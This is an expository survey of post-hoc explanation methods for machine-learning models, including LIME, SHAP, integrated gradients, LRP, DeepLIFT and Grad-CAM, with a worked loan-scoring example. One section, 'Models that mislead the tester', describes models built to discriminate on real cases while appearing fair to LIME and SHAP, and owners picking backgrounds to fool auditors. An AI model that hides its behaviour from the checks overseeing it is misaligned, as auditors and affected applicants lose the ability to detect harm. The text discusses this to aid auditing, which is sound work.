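LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describes how the model behaves near one input. It takes these steps:

1. Generate altered copies of the input, often several thousand.
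2. Query the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually linear, to the weighted results.
5. Report the coefficients as the features' scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ over z of π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as using many features. This closely resembles the regression in KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it uses their weights and no penalty. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the prediction.

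The scores also depend on how widely the altered copies are spread. The refused applicant has an income of 2, and the score stops rising at an income of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every copy has the same weight and incomes are spread evenly over a range centred on 2.

| Incomes in the copies | Slope for income |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.47 |

Each slope is that of the best-fitting straight line over its range. The narrow range is entirely flat, while the wide one includes both the flat part and the steep part where income is below 1. An applicant considering asking for a raise needs the slope from the narrow range. The slope from the wide range shows that income can matter, but no applicant's score changes by 0.47 points per unit of income.

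R² is a useful check on the fit. It measures the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fitted line reproduces. For the wide range, it is 0.48. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found similar values on real data. Patel used a random forest to predict from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 of them. LIME's median R² was 0.545, so in a typical case its linear model missed nearly half of the variation in the neighbourhood it was fitted to.

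Patel had switched off a default setting that sorts each numerical feature into four bins. Switching it back on raised the median R² to about 0.62, but each score then measures the effect of being in a certain bin, such as an age group, rather than of getting older. Users who leave the default on may not notice this change in meaning.

### Marginal and conditional removal

Setting missing features to zero is convenient for the lending example, but an age of zero makes little sense. Most Shapley software therefore averages over values from real data, in one of two ways:

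- Marginal removal draws the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the features that remain. The output is v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].
- Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the features that remain. The output is v(T) = E[f(X), given that X_T = x_T].

Here x is the case being explained, X is a random case, and the subscripts mark the features in T and the remaining features. The two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

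Suppose a model takes two features and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the model's output for the case x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Features present | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

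The methods differ when only x₂ is present. Conditional removal gives an output of 1 because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1. Marginal removal ignores that connection and uses the average value of x₁, which is 0.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue for marginal removal. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, and a tester can change x₂ without changing x₁. They say x₂ should get no credit because this change has no effect on the output. The dummy axiom still allows conditional removal to give x₂ credit, because the axiom applies to v rather than f, and v depends on x₂ under conditional removal. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also objects that conditional removal turns correlations into causal effects that do not exist.

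Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both kinds of removal on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each. Then they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

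This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, moving a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the size of the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment is still a fair illustration of what an applicant would lose by acting on conditional values, some of which belong to features the model barely uses.

### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal can create cases that do not exist. If a form asks for both monthly and annual pay, marginal removal may combine one applicant's monthly pay with another's annual pay. The model was not trained on such forms, so its output may be arbitrary. Conditional removal avoids this if the matching cases are estimated well. *Explaining by Removing* argues that conditional removal is the only kind consistent with the axioms of probability, and that it lets explanations measure how much information each feature carries.

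Giving credit to an unused feature can be useful too. Chen and colleagues used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a model to predict deaths within five years, without giving it body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with features the model used, such as waist size. If the omitted feature had been race, an auditor would want to know that other features could stand in for it. Chen and colleagues admit that a simple check of the correlations could also reveal this.

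Conditional values had a clearer advantage in a biological example, which combined real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model was a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values spread credit to genes that the model had left out.

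Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data, as in the disputes that Freiesleben and König describe. The refused applicant wants to learn about the lender's formula, so marginal removal is the better choice. Conditional removal is more useful to a biologist looking for genes to test.

Someone who knows why the features are correlated can use a third option. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines values that account for the causal relationships between features. These equal the marginal values if all the correlations come from common causes, and the conditional values if all the correlations come from features influencing one another.

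### What the software does

The label "SHAP values" alone doesn't tell a reader whether the values were computed with conditional or marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but used marginal removal as an approximation, because it is much easier to compute. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant and says the most common software uses it, but Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard.

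Marginal Shapley values are also called interventional, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) avoids that name because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not anything in the world.

Conditional values take more work because the tester must estimate a separate average for each set of features. Olsen and Christensen did this with TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN can make predictions from a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly worse than the best in the others, and it took much less time. They used few features so that they could evaluate every set.

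Uncertainty is harder to obtain. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that shapr and xplainfi, two packages that compute conditional Shapley values, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. It proposes a way to calculate such intervals for feature importance over a whole population.

Removing features less realistically may make explanations easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible cases than ordinary marginal removal.

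### Different answers from the same method

KernelSHAP usually fills in left-out features with values from a small random sample of cases, called the background, and a different sample can change the explanation. A marginal Shapley value is the average of the values computed against each background case. The refused applicant's values are 3, 2 and 1 against the applicant with zeros for everything, and 0, −3 and 0 against the approved applicant with savings of 2. With both in the background, the values average to 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so savings can count for or against the applicant depending on who is in the sample.

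Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters using backgrounds of 100 cases, a common size. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the main factors were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

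On a large credit dataset, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons when the model was FT-Transformer, a neural network. Because the dataset had only ten features, KernelSHAP could query every set of features, so most of the disagreement probably came from the background data. Disagreement was much rarer on two other datasets, where the top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs.

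The scores usually changed little, but several features had nearly equal scores, so even a small shift could change their ranks. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who sees the scores, but not for an applicant who receives only the top three reasons.

Replacing the random sample with a few typical cases made the runs agree with each other, but the top features often differed from those found with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the explanation and reporting how much it varies. This can be slow, since explaining 9,000 predictions once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

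Patel found much less variation than Hwang and colleagues. Two KernelSHAP runs on the census data had a median rank correlation of 0.997, and two LIME runs had 0.944. The top three features were typically the same. The results may differ partly because Patel's noise came from sampling feature sets and altered copies, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new backgrounds.

Reruns also provide a baseline for judging other changes. Patel rounded people's ages into bins in six ways without retraining the model. In four of the six tests, LIME's score for age changed no more than it did between ordinary reruns, so without the reruns Patel could have mistaken noise for an effect of rounding.

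### Models that mislead the tester

Unrealistic inputs create a security problem as well as a statistical one, because a model that can tell altered inputs from real ones can treat them differently. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but used a harmless feature on the kind of inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts that, in tests on income and reoffending, both methods consistently made these models look fair, and the models lost little predictive accuracy.

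Later work has confirmed the weakness. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) recreated such models for credit scoring and criminal justice. In nine of its ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first at most 5% of the time. In the tenth, the decoy still ranked first more often than the sensitive feature. *SHLIME* (2025) replicated the original result and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias better.

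The owner can also mislead an auditor without changing the model, by choosing a background or neighbourhood that makes the explanation look favourable, so the auditor should choose these independently. Conditional removal may make deception harder because its inputs look more like real ones, but the auditor should also examine the model's decisions on real cases. Any discrimination against real applicants occurs in those decisions, even if the model treats artificial cases fairly.

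## Extraction from gradients and internal signals

Someone with full access to a neural network can use its gradients and activations, as well as its outputs, to explain it. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and the activations are the intermediate values the network computes between input and output.

### The gradient at one input

The simplest method reports the gradient itself. In the lending example, the score is 3·min(I, 1) + S + 2·S·G. If we treat the guarantor variable as a number that can take any value, the gradient has three parts:

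- for income, 3 if I is below 1 and 0 if it is above 1
- for savings, 1 + 2·G
- for the guarantor, 2·S

The refused applicant has an income of 2, savings of 1 and a guarantor, so the gradient is 0 for income, 3 for savings and 2 for the guarantor.

The income and savings figures match the earlier counterfactual, in which only more savings would get the applicant the loan. The guarantor figure of 2 doesn't help the applicant, who already has a guarantor.

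For a photograph, a saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. A single backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes the whole map, however many pixels there are.

Gradients depend on the units of each feature. If the lender recorded savings in units a thousand times smaller, the gradient for savings would fall from 3 to 0.003 and the guarantor would rank first. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, a method called gradient × input, removes this dependence. It gives 0, 3 and 2, which add up to 5, although the score is 6.

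### Saturation

Income earns half the applicant's points but has a gradient of zero because it is above the cap, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a serious defect in an attribution method. They require that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score.

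Removing one feature at a time gives income its 3 points, but saturation can make that method fail too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero.

Gradients can also change abruptly when the score barely changes. At an income of 0.99, gradient × input attributes 2.97 points to income, and at 1.01 it attributes 0.

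SmoothGrad softens such jumps by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies of this applicant have an income below 1, so the average gradient for income is about 0.48. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Smoothing makes the map easier to read, but the lender doesn't use the smoothed model, so the 0.48 has the same drawback as LIME's slope from a wide neighbourhood.

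### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The path starts from an applicant with zeros for every feature, and at each α, income is 2α while savings and guarantor are both α.

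| Feature | Gradient along the path | Average gradient | Change from baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 until α = 1/2, then 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Savings | 1 + 2α | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Guarantor | 2α | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions add up to 6, as the Shapley values did. For integrated gradients this property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. On each tiny step along the path, each feature contributes its gradient times its own small change, and these contributions add up to the change in the score. A feature's attribution is the sum of its contributions over all the steps, so the attributions add up to the total change in the score.

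Completeness fails if the output jumps. The lender's decision switches from 1 to 0 between the approved applicant from earlier sections (income 1, savings 2, guarantor) and the refused one. Integrated gradients can explain the lender's score, but for the decision it would give every feature zero, because the decision's gradient is zero everywhere except at the switch.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and using more points if it is too far off.

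That check can miss errors that cancel out. With only five points, the lending example gives 2.4 for income, 2.2 for savings and 1.2 for the guarantor. The total of 5.8 is just 3% too low, but income's attribution is 20% too low. It is safer to double the number of points and see whether any individual attribution changes.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in networks. One network, which classified questions by the type of answer they needed, treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined its features.

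### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The low score alone is not enough, because imperceptible changes to a photograph can make it score zero for the object it shows.

Black pixels don't differ from a black baseline, so the formula always gives them an attribution of zero, even if the network recognises black cats by their fur.

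Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what we want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence being explained. For the refused applicant, the approved applicant is a sensible choice, and the attributions then match the Shapley values for that baseline.

Another option, expected gradients, averages the results over many baselines from the data. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the signs of most features' attributions. They argue that this is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. That seems right, since changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with.

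### When integrated gradients match Shapley values

With the zero baseline, the attributions of 3, 2 and 1 also match the Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the two methods agree on a product when its features have equal exponents. Shapley values divide the product equally among its features, while integrated gradients divide it in proportion to their exponents. Savings and the guarantor both have an exponent of 1 in 2·S·G, so both methods give them 1 point each from that term. Income has a term to itself and receives all of it under both methods.

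A small change to the formula makes the methods give different results. The table shows how each method divides the two interaction points under three versions of the formula, all of which give this applicant a score of 6.

| Interaction term | Shapley: savings, guarantor | Integrated gradients: savings, guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| 2·S·G | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2·S²·G | 1, 1 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| 2·S·G² | 1, 1 | 2/3, 4/3 |

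The last row is a problem for yes-or-no features. G is always 0 or 1, so replacing G with G² leaves every real applicant's score the same. But the path passes through fractional values such as G = 0.5, where the two formulas differ. Shapley values with the same baseline use only G = 0 and G = 1, so they are the better choice here.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also differ on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller number along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

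"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind to treat interchangeable features equally, but other researchers found counterexamples in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients are unique under other sets of axioms. One of these axioms is that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions. They still think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best.

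### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the output by working backwards through the network. Each unit has a relevance, its share of the output, and passes it down to the units that fed it. The basic rule is

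Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the upper layer, Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer below, and zⱼₖ is what j contributed to k, its activation times the weight between them.

Suppose the lower layer has two units with activations of 2 and 1, and the upper layer has units A and B with relevances of 6 and 3. A has weights of 1 and 2, so it receives 2 + 2 = 4. B has weights of 2 and −1, so it receives 4 − 1 = 3.

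| Lower unit | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 2 | 2/4 × 6 = 3 | 4/3 × 3 = 4 | 7 |
| Activation 1 | 2/4 × 6 = 3 | −1/3 × 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The layer passes down exactly the 9 points it received. Repeating this step for every layer divides the whole output among the input features, provided the rule leaves out biases (the constants that units add to their inputs).

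The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit received contributions of 2 and −1.9, it would pass 20 times its relevance to the first contributor and −19 times to the second. One remedy adds a small constant to the denominator. Another, LRP-γ, multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before calculating the shares. With γ = 1, the totals in the example become about 6.4 and 2.6.

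*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* notes that with γ = 0, the LRP explanation is typically noisy and coincides with gradient × input, so it has the same saturation problem. Larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, give more stable explanations that in practice come closer to Shapley values. Users therefore need to report which LRP rule they used.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. It replaces the gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input.

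We can apply it to the earlier network that caps the sum of two inputs at 1. The network first computes p = 1 − i₁ − i₂, then h = max(0, p), then the output y = 1 − h.

| | Reference: both inputs 0 | Actual: both inputs 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. From each input to p, the multiplier is the weight, −1.
2. From p to h, it is −1 divided by −2, or 1/2. The ordinary gradient here is 0, which is why gradients fail.
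3. From h to y, it is −1.
4. Multiplying the three gives 1/2. Each input rose by 1, so each gets a score of 1/2.

The scores add up to the change in the output. One backward pass is enough, whereas integrated gradients need many.

But DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always return the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues provide an example with inputs of 3 and 1 and a zero baseline:

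| Network | Output | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) | 1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Both networks subtract 1, but at different stages. LRP has the same weakness, so integrated gradients are better for explaining a score to a loan applicant.

When the output is the smaller of two inputs, the rule in step 2 gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients do. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading because both inputs matter, and they designed a second rule, RevealCancel, to approximate Shapley values more closely.

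### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers at the level of regions. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer has many channels. A channel is a grid that records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to parts of objects and still keep their positions. If Aₖ is channel k's grid and y is the score for a class, then

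αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

The weight αₖ measures how strongly the class score responds to the channel. Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where their activations are 4 and 2 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. A cell with activations of 0 and 4 gets −1, which the formula changes to 0, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 × 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Software smoothly enlarges the map to cover the image, but this adds no information.

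This resolution is enough to separate objects. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", but it could not show whether the network had relied on the cat's stripes or its ears. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the result of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the stripes, but later tests cast doubt on that detail.

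Grad-CAM was also better than plain gradients at drawing a box around the object. Its error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradients, counting misclassified images as errors. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a network might recognise a boat by the water around it.

Averaging the gradients over the grid also loses information. If a channel supports the class in one corner and counts against it in another, its weight may be zero, which removes the channel from the map. A later method, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

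### Interventions on activations

The analyst intervenes by running the network on an input, then running it again with one activation set to zero or its average, or replaced with its value for a different input. For example, Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and weights that channel by the relative fall in the class score, whereas Grad-CAM weights it by its average gradient.

A gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change, whereas an intervention makes a change and measures its effect. Suppose the lender's software stores the income as q, computes the shortfall r = max(0, 1 − q), and awards 3 − 3r points for income. For the refused applicant, q is 2 and r is 0. The table shows the effect of replacing each with its value for the applicant who has no income.

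| Internal value | Replacement | Gradient of the score | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| r = 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The gradient gives a correct estimate for r but not for q, because of saturation. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the size of the replacement to estimate the effects of many interventions from one backward pass. Analysts can use it to find promising components, then test those with real interventions.

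The replacement value matters as much as it does for input features. Setting r to zero would change nothing because r is already zero, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the unit plays no part in the score. An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces.

### Attention weights

Another internal signal is the attention weights in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These weights set how much information each token takes from the others. The weights alone don't explain the output. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which very different attention weights gave almost the same prediction, and information can also reach the output by other routes.

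Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information through the network, but it leaves out the layers that process each token separately. An extension of LRP to transformers is more complete because it includes both those layers and the attention layers.

### Randomising the weights

A simple test can show whether a map depends on the trained model at all. If we replace the numbers in the lender's formula with random ones, its explanation should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original.

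| Method | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed, so the methods passed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps hardly changed, so the methods failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The maps looked similar, but the signed ranking of the pixels was lost |

The methods in the last row had mixed results. Both multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation between the original and new rankings fell to zero almost immediately when the rankings included positive and negative signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists integrated gradients as passing and omits this difference.

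In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, can produce images much like some saliency maps. People therefore can't judge a map's faithfulness by how sensible it looks.

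### Objections and later results

The outcome of the test depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave different maps for a random network, so both passed. When a photograph has one main object, a trained network and a random one might both respond to its outline, which could make a reasonable method look insensitive.

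This result only weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation. The method can reflect what a network has learned, but the 2018 results show that it doesn't always, and a developer looking for a fault can't tell when it does.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) mostly agreed with the original findings. The maps from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. The paper also suggested that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a method could pass the check because its map became noisy rather than because the original map was faithful.

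Passing the tests is weak evidence, because a program that turned the weights into a random-looking pattern would pass without explaining anything. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and treat each result as applying only to the implementation and dataset tested.

The same caution applies to a result for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested the saliency maps of HiT, an image transformer that produces its own maps. Randomising the model's weights changed the maps greatly. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, as the paper suggests. The test also provides little evidence about how Grad-CAM or integrated gradients behave on other transformers.

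### Cost and access

The table compares the computation needed to explain one prediction about a 100 × 100 pixel image. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes.

| Method | Access needed | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LRP | Gradients or internal values | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | Internal values | 2 forward, 1 backward |
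| Grad-CAM | One layer's activations and gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 forward and backward |
| Switching off each of K channels | Internal values | K + 1 forward |
| Removing each pixel in turn | Outputs only | 10,001 forward |
| Shapley values, for a single order | Outputs only | About 10,000 forward |

Gradients have a large advantage when there are thousands of features, but query-only methods can reduce the difference by grouping pixels into regions. Removing 50 regions one at a time takes only 51 runs. The advantage disappears when there are very few features. The lending example needs 8 queries for exact Shapley values, fewer than the usual number of steps for integrated gradients.

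Integrated gradients works on any network whose gradients can be computed, whereas LRP and DeepLIFT need a suitable rule for every type of layer. None of these methods suits decision trees, because a tree's output is flat between its splits and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Lenders that use tree models need TreeSHAP or a query-only method.

An outside auditor can still estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and comparing the outputs. This takes one query per feature plus one for the original input, so it is practical for a loan application but slow for a photograph. It also fails if the lender reports only approvals and refusals, because a slight change will almost never reverse a decision.

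## How well the four-part scheme classifies real methods

The table classifies 14 post-hoc methods by target, drivers, family and extraction mechanism. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output over a dataset as one feature varies.

| Method | Target | Drivers | Family | Extraction mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One output | Input features | Scores | Queries on altered inputs, then a fitted linear model |
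| KernelSHAP | One output | Input features | Scores | Queries on altered inputs, then a weighted regression |
| TreeSHAP | One output | Input features | Scores | Calculation from the branches of the trees |
| SAGE | Loss over a dataset | Input features | Scores | Queries on altered inputs, then Shapley averaging |
| Partial dependence | Average output | One input feature | Curve | Queries that vary the feature in every case |
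| Integrated gradients | One output | Input features | Scores | Gradients at points between baseline and input |
| DeepLIFT | One output | Input features | Scores | Differences in activation, passed back through the network |
| Grad-CAM | One class score | Image regions | Scores, as a heat map | Gradients and activations of one layer |
| Anchors | One decision | Input features | Rule | Queries on altered inputs, with a search over rules |
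| Counterfactual search | One output, against a desired one | Input features | Counterfactual | Search over inputs, by queries or gradients |
| TREPAN | The model's decisions in general | Input features | Tree | Queries on generated cases, then a fitted tree |
| TCAV | One class score, over many cases | Concepts | Scores | Fitted boundary between activations, then gradients |
| Influence functions | Loss on one case | Training examples | Scores | First and second derivatives with respect to the weights |
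| Interventions on activations | One output | Internal components | Scores | Replacing activations and rerunning the network |

LIME, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same entries for target, drivers and family. Each could give a refused loan applicant one score for income, one for savings and one for the guarantor. Of the four entries, only the extraction mechanism helps explain why the scores might differ between methods.

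### Methods that are hard to classify

The name SHAP covers several computations. Besides KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT's rules, and GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. These can give different answers. With only the zero baseline, for example, KernelSHAP would divide a term such as 2·S²·G equally between savings and the guarantor, but GradientSHAP would not, because it is then the same as integrated gradients.

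An analyst who reports only "SHAP values" does not specify the extraction mechanism. "TreeSHAP" is also incomplete, because the method has both an original version and a setting that fills in missing features from a background sample, and the two give different results when features are correlated.

Surrogate trees are awkward to classify because the name covers both how the explanation is made and what the reader gets. It is clearest to treat fitting a surrogate as an extraction mechanism and the tree as a family. LIME and TREPAN both fit a simpler model to the original model's outputs, but LIME shows the reader only coefficients, while TREPAN shows the whole tree. An analyst could also fit a tree and report only the importance of each feature in it, which would put the explanation in the family of scores.

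Counterfactuals are hard to classify because the name specifies only the family. The target is a contrast, such as why the applicant scored 6 and not 7. The extraction mechanism could be a search by gradients or by trial and error. The drivers also differ from those of an attribution method, which scores every feature on a list. A counterfactual search picks the few features to change, so "input features" in the table describes the candidates for change.

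TCAV has two possible targets. The concept vector describes how a layer represents stripes, and the TCAV score describes how the zebra class score responds to them. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, classify TCAV as explaining the model's inner representation. The table above lists the class score instead, because TCAV's final output describes that score.

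### How other taxonomies classify the same methods

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss taxonomies. Speith chose them as representative and did not search the literature systematically. They fall into four groups:

| Basis of the taxonomy | Papers | Typical categories | Suggested users |
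|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | 1 | Changing inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | People developing new methods |
| Result | 1 | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | People choosing a method for an application |
| Concepts | 5 | Local or global, model-agnostic or model-specific | People who want an overview of the field |
| Mixture | 4 | Simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | Newcomers |

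The mixed taxonomies present their categories as alternatives, but a method can belong to several. LIME belongs to all four categories in the last row because it fits a simpler model, scores the features, draws a chart and explains a single prediction. Speith advises caution with these taxonomies for that reason, but also recommends them to newcomers, which seems inconsistent.

The same method often has different labels in different taxonomies. The four-part scheme shows which of these differences are real conflicts:

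| Method | Labels | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model, simplification, feature importance | The first two describe extraction, the last describes family |
| TCAV | Concept model, meta-explanation | Drivers, extraction |
| Counterfactuals | Local explanation, example-based explanation | Target, family |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based, structure-based | Both describe extraction |
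| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based, perturbation-based | Both describe extraction |

The labels for LIME are compatible because "surrogate model" and "simplification" both mean fitting a simpler model, and the reader receives feature importance as the result. The labels for TCAV are also compatible because a meta-explanation combines several explanations, as TCAV does when it counts the pictures with a positive sensitivity.

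Classifications of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients conflict. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, meaning that it works by changing the input, and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller classify integrated gradients as perturbation-based and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the model's structure. Separating family from extraction mechanism does not resolve this conflict, because all four labels are about extraction.

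Each method in fact does a bit of both. Dividing the extraction mechanism into two entries would remove the conflict:

| Method | Inputs on which it runs the model | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The applicant's | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Many points between the baseline and the applicant's | Gradients |
| DeepLIFT | The baseline and the applicant's | Activations |
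| KernelSHAP | Mixtures of the applicant's values and background values | Outputs |

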